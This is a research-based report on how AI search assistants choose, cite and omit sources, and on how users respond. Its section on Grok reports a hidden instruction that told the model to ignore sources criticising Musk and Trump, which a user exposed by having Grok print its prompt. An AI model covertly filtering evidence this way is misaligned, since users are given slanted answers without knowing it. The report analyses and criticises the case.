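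Together, these papers do not show that AI search is generally more or less credible than ordinary search. All tested systems from 2024 or 2025, and the ranking of particular products may have changed since.

### Unreliable sources that got through

An assistant's sources can be credible on average and still fail on the subjects where people are most likely to meet false claims. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested four assistants on 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles. They asked about each claim in six ways, three posing as a person checking it and three as someone who already believed it.

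| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sources per answer | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Credible share of rated sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Low-credibility share of rated sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Answers citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |

Only 2% of GPT-5's rated sources were low-credibility, but 15% of its answers cited at least one disinformation site. An assistant that cites 20 sources in an answer has many chances to include a bad one, so readers can encounter bad sources often even when the rate per citation is low. Some of these answers, though, may have cited a site to reject its claims.

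The assistants cited low-credibility sources most in answers about the war in Ukraine and climate change. Across the four assistants, Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sources in answers about the war, and about three-quarters of these led to outlets tied to Russian propaganda. Asking as someone who believed the claim in question raised GPT-4o's share of low-credibility citations only slightly, from 1.8% to 2.7%, and hardly changed Perplexity's.

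GPT-5's low-credibility share was 0.4% when it used its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, and 2.2% when it didn't. The averages imply that it used this mode in only about a tenth of its answers. If ChatGPT chose when to use it, those answers may have concerned easier claims, so the mode may explain only part of the difference.

About 89% of the answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited at least one fact-checking site. The test was easier in one respect, because fact-checkers had already written about every claim. A new rumor that no reliable page addresses would be a harder test.

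NPR compared how chatbots and search engines handled foreign propaganda. The chatbots failed less often, although they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as search engines linked to them, so they seem to have handled these sources better without leaving them out. An assistant that excluded all state media could not show users what the Russian government says about its war.

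Fake local newspapers are harder to handle because readers have no reason to suspect them. According to Lawfare, a July 2024 NewsGuard audit found that ten leading AI models repeated stories from a Russian influence operation 31.75% of the time. The models treated propaganda fronts such as the "Boston Times" and the "Flagstaff Post" as real local outlets. In a town with few real news outlets, such a site may face little competition in search results.

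In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) looked for AI-written pages among the sources that AI assistants cite. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real or realistic questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, and the share was highest in answers about the environment.

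An AI-written page can be accurate, so that 16% is not an error rate, and detection programs make mistakes. The figure also counts each page once, however often the assistants cited it, so it doesn't measure how often users see such pages. The concern is that a page written by one model may repeat that model's errors, and a second model may then cite the page as if it were independent evidence.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that 90% of chatbot answers about the midterm elections had a material flaw. Forum AI put 3,136 questions on many subjects to four chatbots and had experts judge 12,542 answers. The 90% combines factual errors, partisan slant and poor choice of sources, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots chose bad sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the midterm answers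 had at least one factual error, which means most of the flawed answers had only other kinds of problems.

### Why a source may be missing

In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, published *Revealed*, which tested four AI tools on 100 news queries. It reported that ChatGPT never cited the BBC, the UK's most used and most trusted news outlet.

| | Share of answers citing the BBC | Share citing *The Guardian* |
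|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0% | 58% |
| Gemini | 0% | 53% |
| Perplexity | 36% | Not given |
| Google AI Overviews | 52.5% | Not given |

Nobody would guess from the BBC's reputation that its absence was a penalty for unreliability, and other explanations fit better. A source can be missing for at least four reasons, which call for different evidence:

| Cause | Who decides | Evidence that would point to it |
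|---|---|---|
| The assistant treats it as unreliable | The model or the company behind it | The search returns the page, but the model passes over it because of who published it |
| The search engine ranks it low | The search engine | The page is missing from the results, though the assistant is free to open it |
| The publisher blocks the assistant | The publisher | The site's instructions to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, refuse the company's crawler |
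| The company has no license | The publisher and the company together | Citations begin or rise soon after the two sign a deal |

Only the first cause is clearly a decision about contested content. The second may be one too, if the search engine demotes unreliable sites, but a page can also rank low because it matches the query poorly.

The BBC's case mostly involves the third and fourth causes. The BBC has tried to keep AI companies from using its content, and IPPR thinks ChatGPT is complying. The BBC was also absent from Google's Gemini but appeared in about 32 of the 61 Google AI Overviews in the test. This supports the same explanation, since Google is unlikely to consider the BBC reliable in one product and unreliable in the other.

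Blocking and licensing are hard to separate, since a publisher may block a company to make it pay for a license. Assistants also sometimes cite publishers that haven't given permission. The BBC threatened Perplexity with legal action in 2025 for using its content without permission, but Perplexity still cited it in more than a third of answers.

*The Guardian* has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, and IPPR suggests that such deals help explain why assistants use some outlets much more than others. That is plausible, but *The Guardian* was also the most common source for Google's Gemini. It is free to read and covers most major news, so it might have been cited often without a deal. Comparing its citations before and after the agreement would give better evidence.

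The test was small, and its headline comparison of the BBC with the right-leaning channel GB News is based on very few answers. ChatGPT cited GB News in about three answers out of 100. It cited the *Daily Mail* in 0%, the same as the BBC. IPPR does not explain the *Daily Mail* figure, which may have a different cause from the BBC's.

When sites block AI crawlers, they can also make an assistant's sources worse without anyone intending it. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research showing that reputable news sites block these crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. For example, 90 reputable pages and 10 unreliable ones might cover a news event. If 60% of the reputable pages and 10% of the unreliable ones block the assistant, it can choose from 36 reputable pages and nine unreliable ones. The unreliable share doubles from 10% to 20%, even though the assistant judges sources the same way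 as before. Platforms that demote posts rarely have this problem, because publishers want to be in the feed.

### What a count of citations leaves out

Suppose an audit finds that an assistant rarely cites a certain outlet. For questions that the outlet has covered, its citation rate is the product of three things:

citation rate = a × r × u

Here a is the chance that the assistant can open the outlet's page, r is the chance that the search returns the page if so, and u is the chance that the model cites it once the search has returned it. Three imaginary outlets could all end up with the same rate:

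| | Open to the assistant (a) | Returned by the search (r) | Cited once returned (u) | Citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet A | 100% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Outlet B | 100% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Outlet C | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

Three outlets could each have a citation rate of 5% for different reasons: outlet A ranks low in the search engine, the model usually doesn't select outlet B, and outlet C blocks access to most of its pages. An audit that counts only citations can't show which outlet the assistant demoted, or whether it demoted any of them.

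Even outlet B may not have been deliberately penalized. Zhang and colleagues found that the pages AI tools cited were easier to read than those in ordinary results, with an average US school grade level of 14.6 compared with 18.2. The cited pages also had slightly more structured code. A model could therefore leave out an outlet because its pages are hard to read or poorly structured, and the omission would look like an editorial choice.

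Many answers cite no sources, so an audit of citations would miss any unreliable page a model used to write them. In the same study, 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. *The Rise of AI Search* found references in only 50% of Google's AI Overviews about COVID-19, a subject full of contested claims, compared with 92% of those on other subjects.

The citations that appear can also be wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* reports that the tools usually gave incorrect or speculative answers when they should have declined. According to *The Rise of AI Search*, they cited incorrect news sources 60% of the time. An outlet may therefore get credit for an article it never published, while the outlet that did the reporting seems to be missing.

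An auditor who had the search results, along with the model's queries, the pages it consulted and the pages it cited, could estimate r and u separately. Miyazaki and Thompson could see the models' queries and citations, and OpenAI gives developers the full list of pages its model consulted. To test whether the publisher's name matters, the auditor could give the model the same article under two different publishers' names. If the model used the article less often under one name, the name would be the cause. Showing that the company intended this would still require its instructions to the model or its internal documents.

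None of the audits above provides that evidence. Right-leaning outlets got about 1% of news citations or less in Yang's data, but the data do not include the pages that the searches returned and the models did not cite. The low share could come from the models' selection of sources, the search engines' ranking, publishers' blocks, or a shortage of relevant articles from those outlets, since most of the questions were not about politics.

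## Telling an assistant which sources to trust: Iceland's EU service and Grok

Outsiders have been able to read two assistants' instructions about sources instead of inferring them from citations. One is a public information service in Iceland, whose developers told it to prefer official and reputable sites. The other is Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in February 2025 briefly had an instruction to ignore certain criticism of Musk and Donald Trump.

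### A vetted archive and the open web

The University of Iceland runs Evrópuvefurinn, a website that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The government funds it but does not control its content. The site had been largely dormant since 2013, when Iceland suspended its application to join the EU. The university was reviving it before a referendum, scheduled for August 29, 2026, on whether to resume membership talks.

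Before the relaunch, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues compared two ways for Google's Gemini to answer questions (*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, 2026). In one, Gemini received the most relevant articles from the site's archive of about 670 answers, which experts wrote between 2011 and 2013. In the other, it searched the open web. They used AI to write 287 questions about the referendum debate, and Gemini answered each one both ways.

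Five reviewers, whom the paper calls experts, then made 551 evaluations of 449 of these answers. They were paid social science students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, with a background in EU affairs.

| | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 262 | 187 |
| Evaluations that found the question answered | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Reasons a reviewer could give for a flag | Outdated | Untrustworthy or irrelevant |
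| Publishable with minor edits | 52% | 67% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

The archive was trustworthy but often had nothing on the question. Of the archive answers that failed to address the question, 87% included a statement that the archive lacked enough information. When the archive did cover a question, the answer was usually good, though those may have been the easier questions.

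The archive's age was only part of the problem, so adding recent articles would not be enough. Reviewers found that 55% of archive answers to questions about historical context failed to address the question, close to the 59% for questions about positions in the current debate.

The two flag rates are not comparable, because reviewers could flag archive articles only for being out of date. The 35% figure also needs careful reading, because reviewers flagged 110 of 1,088 web citations, or about 10%, and some applied an academic standard. Of their 77 written comments on web sources, 17 objected to a partisan outlet and 16 to an opinion piece, but 15 asked for a primary source and six reported a broken link. Another six objected to Wikipedia, and one reviewer wrote that "everyone and their grandmother can write on it".

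Two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers, so there is little evidence of how often they would agree. The 35% is the share of web answers in which a reviewer objected to a source. It does not measure how often the service gave people false information.

Readers would have had trouble spotting these sources by themselves. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others, and showed no statistically significant difference in how well they read or how often they contained invented claims.

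Whether the archive was the safer choice depends on how bad a missing answer is. About 65% of the reviewed web answers had no flagged source, and 93% of those addressed the question. Roughly 60% of web answers therefore passed both tests, compared with at most 48.5% of archive answers. A person who gets no answer from a public service may ask a commercial chatbot instead, which would search the same open web.

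### What a list in the prompt changed

The web version already had a soft allowlist. Its instructions listed just under 100 preferred domains, including EU institutions, Icelandic ministries, statistics offices and a few news outlets. They also told the model to avoid using blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites as evidence, but allowed other reputable sources when these added something.

To measure the effect, Einarsson and colleagues ran the 287 questions twice more, once with the full instructions and once without the section on choosing sources. Listed domains received 12% of citations without the section and 21% with it. Citations to listed domains rose from about 160 to about 250, while citations to other domains fell from about 1,170 to about 935.

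Einarsson and colleagues conclude that an instruction in the prompt influences the model's choice of sources but doesn't control it. That is fair, but the 21% is low partly because the list had no Icelandic-language news outlet, although much of the debate took place in Icelandic. The model cited Vísir, a large Icelandic news site, 107 times and the public broadcaster RÚV 50 times. If the list had included those two outlets, the share would have been about 34% with the same citations.

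A citation from outside the list was also not necessarily bad, nor did it necessarily violate the instructions, which allowed exceptions. The model can favor a listed site only if the search returns one, and the test did not separate the search engine's effect on the result from the model's.

In the archive version, the model also had only a written instruction to say when the material was insufficient, and it usually complied, which suggests that it did not ignore instructions in general. The difference is probably that the developers chose which archive articles the model received, while a search engine chose the pages from the open web.

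A strict allowlist works at that earlier step, removing every other site before the model sees any results. Iceland's list would just fit within OpenAI's limit of 100 allowed domains. Nobody tested it that way, but a rough calculation suggests that about 36% of answers would lose every source they cited. The answers had 4.3 citations on average, and each citation had a 79% chance of being off the list. Treating those chances as independent gives 0.79^4.3, or about 0.36.

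The model could then search again and find listed pages it had missed, which would lower that figure. But listed sources probably cluster in answers about EU law and statistics, which would raise it. An assistant with no permitted sources should decline, as the archive version did, though it might also answer from memory, because a strict allowlist only controls what the model reads during a search.

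### The missing public broadcaster

RÚV is Iceland's most widely used news source, and in a national survey 62% of people rated it politically independent, more than any other outlet. The service never cited RÚV in the 287 original web answers. Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership and that 15% rated independent, appeared in 30 of those answers.

In the prompt test, however, the same model cited RÚV 50 times with the list and 50 times without it. It cited Útvarp Saga only 10 times in each version. So neither a complete block on the service's search tool nor the list alone can explain RÚV's absence from the original answers. The researchers ran the test a few days apart from the original answers and made the model return its citations in a fixed format. They also traced redirected links to their final page, so some of the difference may come from how they counted.

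Einarsson and colleagues rightly treat this as a finding about the whole system, because small technical changes altered which outlets it cited more than the list did. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* describes a similar instability. In Chris Green's analysis of 9,946 completed searches, the cited sources changed when ChatGPT moved between internal search systems that users cannot see. This is another reason not to treat an outlet's absence from one audit as a deliberate choice.

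Strictly enforcing Iceland's list would have made RÚV's absence permanent, because RÚV was not on it.

### Who writes the list

The list came from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student built with the help of AI. Nineteen entries were websites of EU institutions. These are the best sources on what EU law says, but the EU is an interested party when Icelanders ask whether joining would be good for them. The news section included European Movement Ireland's site, a pro-European organization's website, although the same instructions told the model to avoid using advocacy groups as evidence for factual claims.

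Einarsson and colleagues warn that restricting a public service to approved sources would give editorial power to whoever maintains the list. They consider this an awkward role for a public body, partly because it could limit what information people can reach. The warning seems especially relevant here because the government that proposed the referendum also funded the service. They also acknowledge that pro-EU views might have affected which sources their reviewers trusted.

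A list of domains is also too crude for some decisions. One reviewer flagged a source where an answer used it as evidence of a fact, but thought the same source was very appropriate in another answer that described the public debate. A strict allowlist would permit both uses or neither.

The researchers prefer measures that leave more choice to the reader, such as showing where information comes from, adding independent labels, and letting users decide which sites to search. They have not tested any of these on users, and the evidence on labels is only modestly encouraging. Their most practical suggestion is to let the web version also use the site's own archive, which they had left off the list so that they could judge the sources the model found elsewhere.

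### Grok's instruction to ignore criticism

On February 23, 2025, an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted part of the instructions that Grok received with its search results. The post, which Latin Times reproduces, includes an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to eWeek, a user had asked Grok to print every instruction it followed when answering "Who is the biggest disinformation spreader on X?"

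xAI confirmed the instruction, which matters because a chatbot can misreport its own instructions. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, who wrote that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk "was not involved at any point", and that xAI removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. In another post, which The Decoder (2025) quotes, he called the change "obviously not in line with our values".

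Only xAI can say whether this account is complete. Even if it is, one employee, without anyone else's approval, changed how Grok treated sources about the company's owner and the US president. Babuschkin argued that the system had worked as it should, because open prompts let users catch the problem. The line indeed did not last long, but xAI relied on people outside the company to find it.

No study measured how many answers Grok's instruction affected, and VentureBeat reports that Walls briefly got Grok to criticize both men despite it. But Iceland's weak result doesn't imply that Grok's instruction also had little effect, because a model can easily ignore a page that a search returned but can't cite a preferred page that the search missed.

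Iceland's list mostly filtered sources by publisher, while Grok's instruction filtered them by conclusion. Grok's rule would exclude a careful investigation that found Musk had spread misinformation, but not a careless blog post that defended him. For the question about disinformation on X, the rule removed evidence for one possible answer. A user would still have seen an answer with citations and had no reason to suspect anything was missing.

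### Grok's later rules

By July 2025, Grok had a broader rule for controversial questions. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an instruction to search for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from media are biased". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* that some users took this as a turn to the right.

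Looking for sources from all sides is reasonable. The second part applies to viewpoints, not to factual reporting, but it singles out the media even though politicians and companies have subjective viewpoints too. A model may also fail to separate a newspaper's opinions from its reporting.

Later that month, xAI told Grok that outside sources "cannot be trusted" on Grok's own identity, behavior or preferences, according to Willison (2025). The company was trying to stop the chatbot from adopting descriptions of itself that it found online, which had caused embarrassing answers. That purpose is sensible, but someone who asks Grok about its past failures may need those outside sources, since the alternative is to rely on the company's own product to describe itself.

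These rules are known because xAI has been unusually open and publishes a collection of Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. But the collection was incomplete in July 2025, as Willison (2025) points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. It was missing a line that xAI had partly blamed for a run of antisemitic posts by Grok. By then, Babuschkin's February post defending open prompts had also disappeared.

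### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI (2025) promises in its *Model Spec*, a document on how its models should behave, to be more transparent when it significantly changes ChatGPT's behavior, for instance through system messages (the company's own standing instructions). An instruction like Grok's would break a commitment described in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use such messages in ChatGPT "to intentionally compromise objectivity".

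The promise covers OpenAI's own products. Companies that build assistants on its models can override the default of objectivity with an explicit instruction, and OpenAI encourages but does not require them to follow its transparency principles. But Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that developers may not present an assistant as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. The *Model Spec* also gives web pages no authority over the model, so a site's instruction to trust that site should have no effect.

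How ChatGPT ranks sites is much less clear. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* mentions "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information" but doesn't name them. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* says any public site can appear and advises website owners to allow OpenAI's search crawler. A publisher whose site rarely appears can check whether it has blocked the crawler, but it can't check whether OpenAI considers the site unreliable.

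Anthropic publishes the main instructions for its Claude apps, but its *System prompts* page says these come from chats with web search turned off. Anthropic has not published the versions for chats with search turned on, which are the most likely to contain rules about sources.

The public version does contain one explicit preference. Since September 2026, it has allowed one Claude model, Fable 5.1, to refer people who ask about illegal drugs to harm-reduction sites such as dancesafe.org, tripsit.me and psychonautwiki.org. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, checked every earlier published prompt and found that none had named an outside website. The purpose is safety and the wording allows other sites, but being one of three examples could still bring a small site many visitors.

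### Purpose, disclosure, enforcement and objections

| | Purpose | Disclosure | Enforcement | Who could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland's preferred sites | Reliable answers before a referendum | Full list in the research paper | Soft | Anyone who reads the paper, including outlets left off the list |
| Iceland's archive | The same | The answer says when the archive falls short | Strict | Users who get no answer |
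| Grok, February 2025 | An employee thought it would help, according to xAI; it shielded Musk and Trump from criticism | No announcement, but users could ask Grok for its prompt | Soft | Users, whose complaints led xAI to remove it |
| ChatGPT search | Relevant, reliable results | General aims only | Unknown | Publishers, but without knowing how ChatGPT ranked them |
| Claude's drug-information sites | Safety | Published prompt | Soft | Anyone who reads the prompt |

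Iceland's list seems much more acceptable than Grok's instruction, mainly because Grok's rule protected the company's owner and excluded sources for reaching a particular conclusion. Iceland's list had a public purpose and mostly named official bodies, although critics of the EU could fairly ask why so many of them belonged to the EU. Openness and strictness don't explain the difference, because both were soft rules that outsiders could read.

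How a rule is enforced also affects whether users can discover it. Grok's users found the February instruction because it was in the prompt, where the model could read and repeat it. If xAI had blocked the same articles in its search tool, the rule would have worked more reliably, but asking Grok to print its instructions would not have revealed it. Asking wouldn't reveal a strict allowlist either, so a public service that uses one would need to publish it (see "Political bias, notice and appeal").

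## How users respond to an assistant's choice of sources

Leaving a source out of an answer may not reduce the publisher's traffic much more than moving it down a list, because few people open the pages an assistant cites. But the omission can still affect what readers learn, because it can change the answer even if nobody looks at the sources.

### How often people open cited pages

The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. When a summary appeared, people opened a page it cited on 1% of visits to the results page. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary.

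The summaries may not explain the whole gap. Google showed them for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. A person who types a full question may need only a sentence in reply. Pew also reran the searches in April, when some results had probably changed, and collected at most three links from each summary, so the 1% may be a little low. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same figures and cautions that they don't establish cause and effect.

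Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had over 1,000 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension hid Google's AI Overviews and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. When a search triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked on outside websites 38 times per 100 searches, compared with 61 times for people whose overviews were hidden. The two groups did not differ on other searches. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in outside clicks at 39.8%.

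The overviews reduced clicks only when they sat at the top of the page, as more than 80% did. Google decides where to put them, so differences between the queries might explain part of that pattern. The table shows clicks on the first three ordinary results when the overview was at the top.

| Place among ordinary results | Clicks per 100 searches, overview shown | Clicks per 100 searches, overview hidden |
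|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 23 |
| Second | 4 | 9 |
| Third | 2 | 5 |

Citations inside the overviews drew about 8% of all clicks, according to the later summary. If that refers to searches with an overview, all the citations together got about three clicks per 100 searches (0.08 × 38). Most summaries in Pew's data cited at least three sources, so a typical source would get one click or less. A publisher would lose about ten clicks by falling from first to third place in the ordinary results below the overview, far more than by losing that citation. The comparison is rough, because first-place pages also tend to match the query better.

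Discussion sites may be an exception. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) found that AI search raised engagement on Reddit, mainly for content about people's experiences, which a short summary can't fully replace. A more interactive AI interface weakened the effect. A site like Reddit could therefore lose new visitors if an overview leaves it out.

People follow links from chatbots even less often. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used records of American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Users visited an outside website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Almost three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it in those ten months.

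The 5.4% is a poor measure of how often people check sources, because many sessions had none to check. ChatGPT can fix a paragraph or explain a formula without searching the web. If only a fifth of the sessions involved a search, and every visit came from those sessions, their rate would be 27%, close to Google's. Shi and colleagues could not see the prompts, so the true rate is unknown.

### What readers miss when a source is missing

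If people rarely open cited pages, a missing source affects them mostly by changing what the answer says. How much the answer changes depends on whether another source says the same thing. If an assistant drops the only outlet that investigated a local official, the allegation could disappear from the answer entirely, whereas dropping one of ten newspapers that carried the same wire story changes almost nothing.

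Readers probably won't notice when an assistant leaves out a source, since few notice even when a whole summary is missing. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, more than 95% of the people whose Google AI Overviews were hidden noticed no change or weren't sure, and they were as satisfied with Google as the other participants.

Users might still find an omitted source by searching elsewhere, but the evidence on this is mixed. Shi and colleagues found that 20 to 30 weeks after households started using ChatGPT, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo had fallen by about 39% of their earlier average, compared with households that started later. But households chose when to start, so ChatGPT may not explain the whole drop. In February 2025, on a date users didn't choose, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Existing users' ordinary searching showed no detectable overall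 change. Households that had searched little beforehand did cut back, by 36%, so they may be the least likely to come across what an assistant omits.

### Trust rises with references, even bad ones

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether references make people trust an AI answer and whether bad references undo the effect. In March and April 2024 they showed 4,927 Americans nine answers written by Google's AI, on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings into a 7-point trust score. One randomly chosen group saw the answers without references, and another saw the same text with clickable references.

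References raised trust by 0.091 points, a statistically significant gain but only 1.5% of the scale's range. The gain was larger among people without a college degree. By topic, it was significant for questions about inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not for gun control, immigration, taxes, health care, vaccines or climate change. Estimates for single questions are less precise, so this pattern is only weak evidence that references raise trust less where people already have firm views.

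Within the group that saw references, Li and Aral spoiled one reference in some answers, using a broken or invented link for five questions and a working link to an irrelevant page for two. Trust in the spoiled answers was 0.021 points lower, which was not a significant difference. The standard error of 0.014 gives a range from a fall of about 0.05 points to a rise of about 0.01. Even the largest fall in that range would cancel only about half the gain from having references.

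Most participants probably never found the bad link. They made 0.33 more clicks per answer when the answer had references. Even if every extra click opened a reference, people opened none for at least two-thirds of these answers. The experiment is good evidence that people overlook bad references, but it can't show how they would react to one they noticed.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations raised trust even when they were random, but trust was lower when participants checked them. Participants chose whether to check, so doubt may have led to checking rather than the reverse.

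Warnings inside the answer had a bigger effect than references. When Li and Aral colored statements by whether Google had found support for them elsewhere, trust fell by 0.157 points. If a company wants readers to be careful with a doubtful claim, it would probably do better to mark the claim than to rely on readers to judge the sources. However, the marks lowered trust even when some of them were green for "supported".

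### Yang's test of what users prefer

The website behind Yang's citation counts also asked users which of two answers they preferred. In 1,534 of these comparisons, both answers cited news and the user picked a winner. Yang analyzed them with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the chance that answer A beats answer B from the differences between them:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …))

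Each d is a difference between the two answers, such as in length or in the share of news citations that went to high-quality outlets, and each β measures how much that difference affects the probability. If A and B are alike in all these ways, every d is 0 and the probability is 50%.

Neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news significantly predicted which answer users chose, but they chose longer answers more often. Yang suggests that users may not look closely at sources as long as there are some, which fits the click data and the trust experiments. But low-quality outlets were rare in these answers, so few comparisons were between clearly good and clearly bad sources, and the test could have missed a modest preference for better sources.

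Preference is also different from trust or belief. A user who asks whether a vaccine is safe may get two answers that both say yes and choose the one with more detail. That choice doesn't show whether the user believed either answer or changed their mind. A user who distrusts both still has to pick one or call it a tie. A company that tuned its assistant to win such comparisons would have little reason to improve its sources, and couldn't tell from the votes whether it was misleading people.

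### Narrower questions, but not always narrower knowledge

*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), an early experiment, raised the concern that conversation itself narrows what people look for. *The Rise of AI Search* summarizes this line of work as showing that people asked for and read a narrower set of views with a conversational assistant than with ordinary search results, and that an opinionated assistant tended to reinforce their existing views.

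Two studies also found that people searched more narrowly with chat, though neither concerned contested content. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), participants described how they had looked for information. Those using ChatGPT began with a narrow query in 33% of their entries, compared with 4% for those using Google, and they reported fewer cases of filtering information by criteria such as credibility. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), people looked for live events in a catalog of music, sports, and arts and theater. People with only the chat searched an average of 1.10 of the three categories, while those with ordinary filters searched 1.87. People with both searched 1.62, so keeping the filters alongside the chat preserved much of the breadth.

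The chat users typed what they expected the catalog to contain and received results that matched. Someone who asks an assistant about a political dispute may also ask for what they expect to find and receive it. If so, they would never have asked for the sources the assistant omitted.

But a narrow question can still get a broad answer. *Search or Chat?* (2026) compared a chatbot with a search engine on debated topics and found no clear difference in how many new arguments people could give afterward (2.77 with the chatbot and 2.58 with the search engine). Given the standard errors, the chatbot's effect could have ranged from about 0.4 fewer arguments to about 0.8 more, so a large loss is unlikely. Attitudes stayed the same for 66.3% of chatbot users and 67.7% of search users.

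AI answers can still change minds, as they did in Leung and Urminsky's experiments with one-sided questions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people's beliefs became more extreme after they checked facts with an AI's help. Participants also often misread which side the AI had taken, so a carefully sourced answer may leave some readers with the wrong conclusion.

An assistant's errors matter more when people stop searching sooner. *The Rise of AI Search* describes two randomized experiments in which people using AI search tools spent half as much time on a task and made fewer queries. They were about as accurate as with ordinary search when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

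Suspicion of bias has the opposite effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people were told that ChatGPT was biased against their party. This made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to see such a bias, and it made ChatGPT less persuasive. The result is the best available clue to how backlash against a source filter might work. People who heard that an assistant excluded their side's outlets might discount its answers on everything else. However, the experiment tested only an accusation of bias and did not change any sources.

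### No test yet of the filter alone

No randomized experiment seems to have changed only an assistant's source filter and then measured belief, perceived bias or later searching. In the closest one, Li and Aral kept the text of each answer the same and swapped a reference. A real filter changes what the assistant reads, so it may also change the text, which is what most people see.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) measured belief and found the increase its title describes. Its chatbot drew on ten news outlets that the researchers had chosen to balance left, right and center. But the study compared having this chatbot with having none, so any benefit could have come from the chatbot itself rather than the choice of outlets.

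A proper test would randomly assign people to use the same assistant with or without the filter, and would show citations to only half of each group. This would separate the effect of changing the answer from the effect of changing the list of sources. Telling some participants about the filter would show whether disclosure causes backlash.

The main difficulty is that a filter leaves most answers alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

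n ≈ 15.7 / d²

Detecting a difference of 0.1 requires 1,570 people per group. But in the test by Vykopal and colleagues, only 15% of GPT-5's answers about disputed claims cited a disinformation site. If a filter shifted beliefs by 0.1 in those answers and not in the rest, the average shift would be 0.015, and each group would need about 70,000 people. A smaller trial on ordinary questions could easily find no effect, much as removing 70% of feed exposure to untrustworthy sources had no measurable effect on Facebook users' beliefs. Researchers could avoid this by first running each question with and without the filter, then testing people only on the questions where the answer changes.

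## Political bias, notice and appeal

A rule against unreliable sources can penalize one political side more than the other even if its wording doesn't refer to politics. In a study published in *Nature*, Mosleh and four colleagues tracked 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US presidential election (described in Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*). Half of the users had used the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second.

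The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 sites for the study. Critics of earlier research had objected to relying on fact-checkers, so the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople. The gap was about fourfold with either set of ratings. Conservatives also shared more low-quality news in seven other datasets, which covered 2016 to 2023 and 16 countries.

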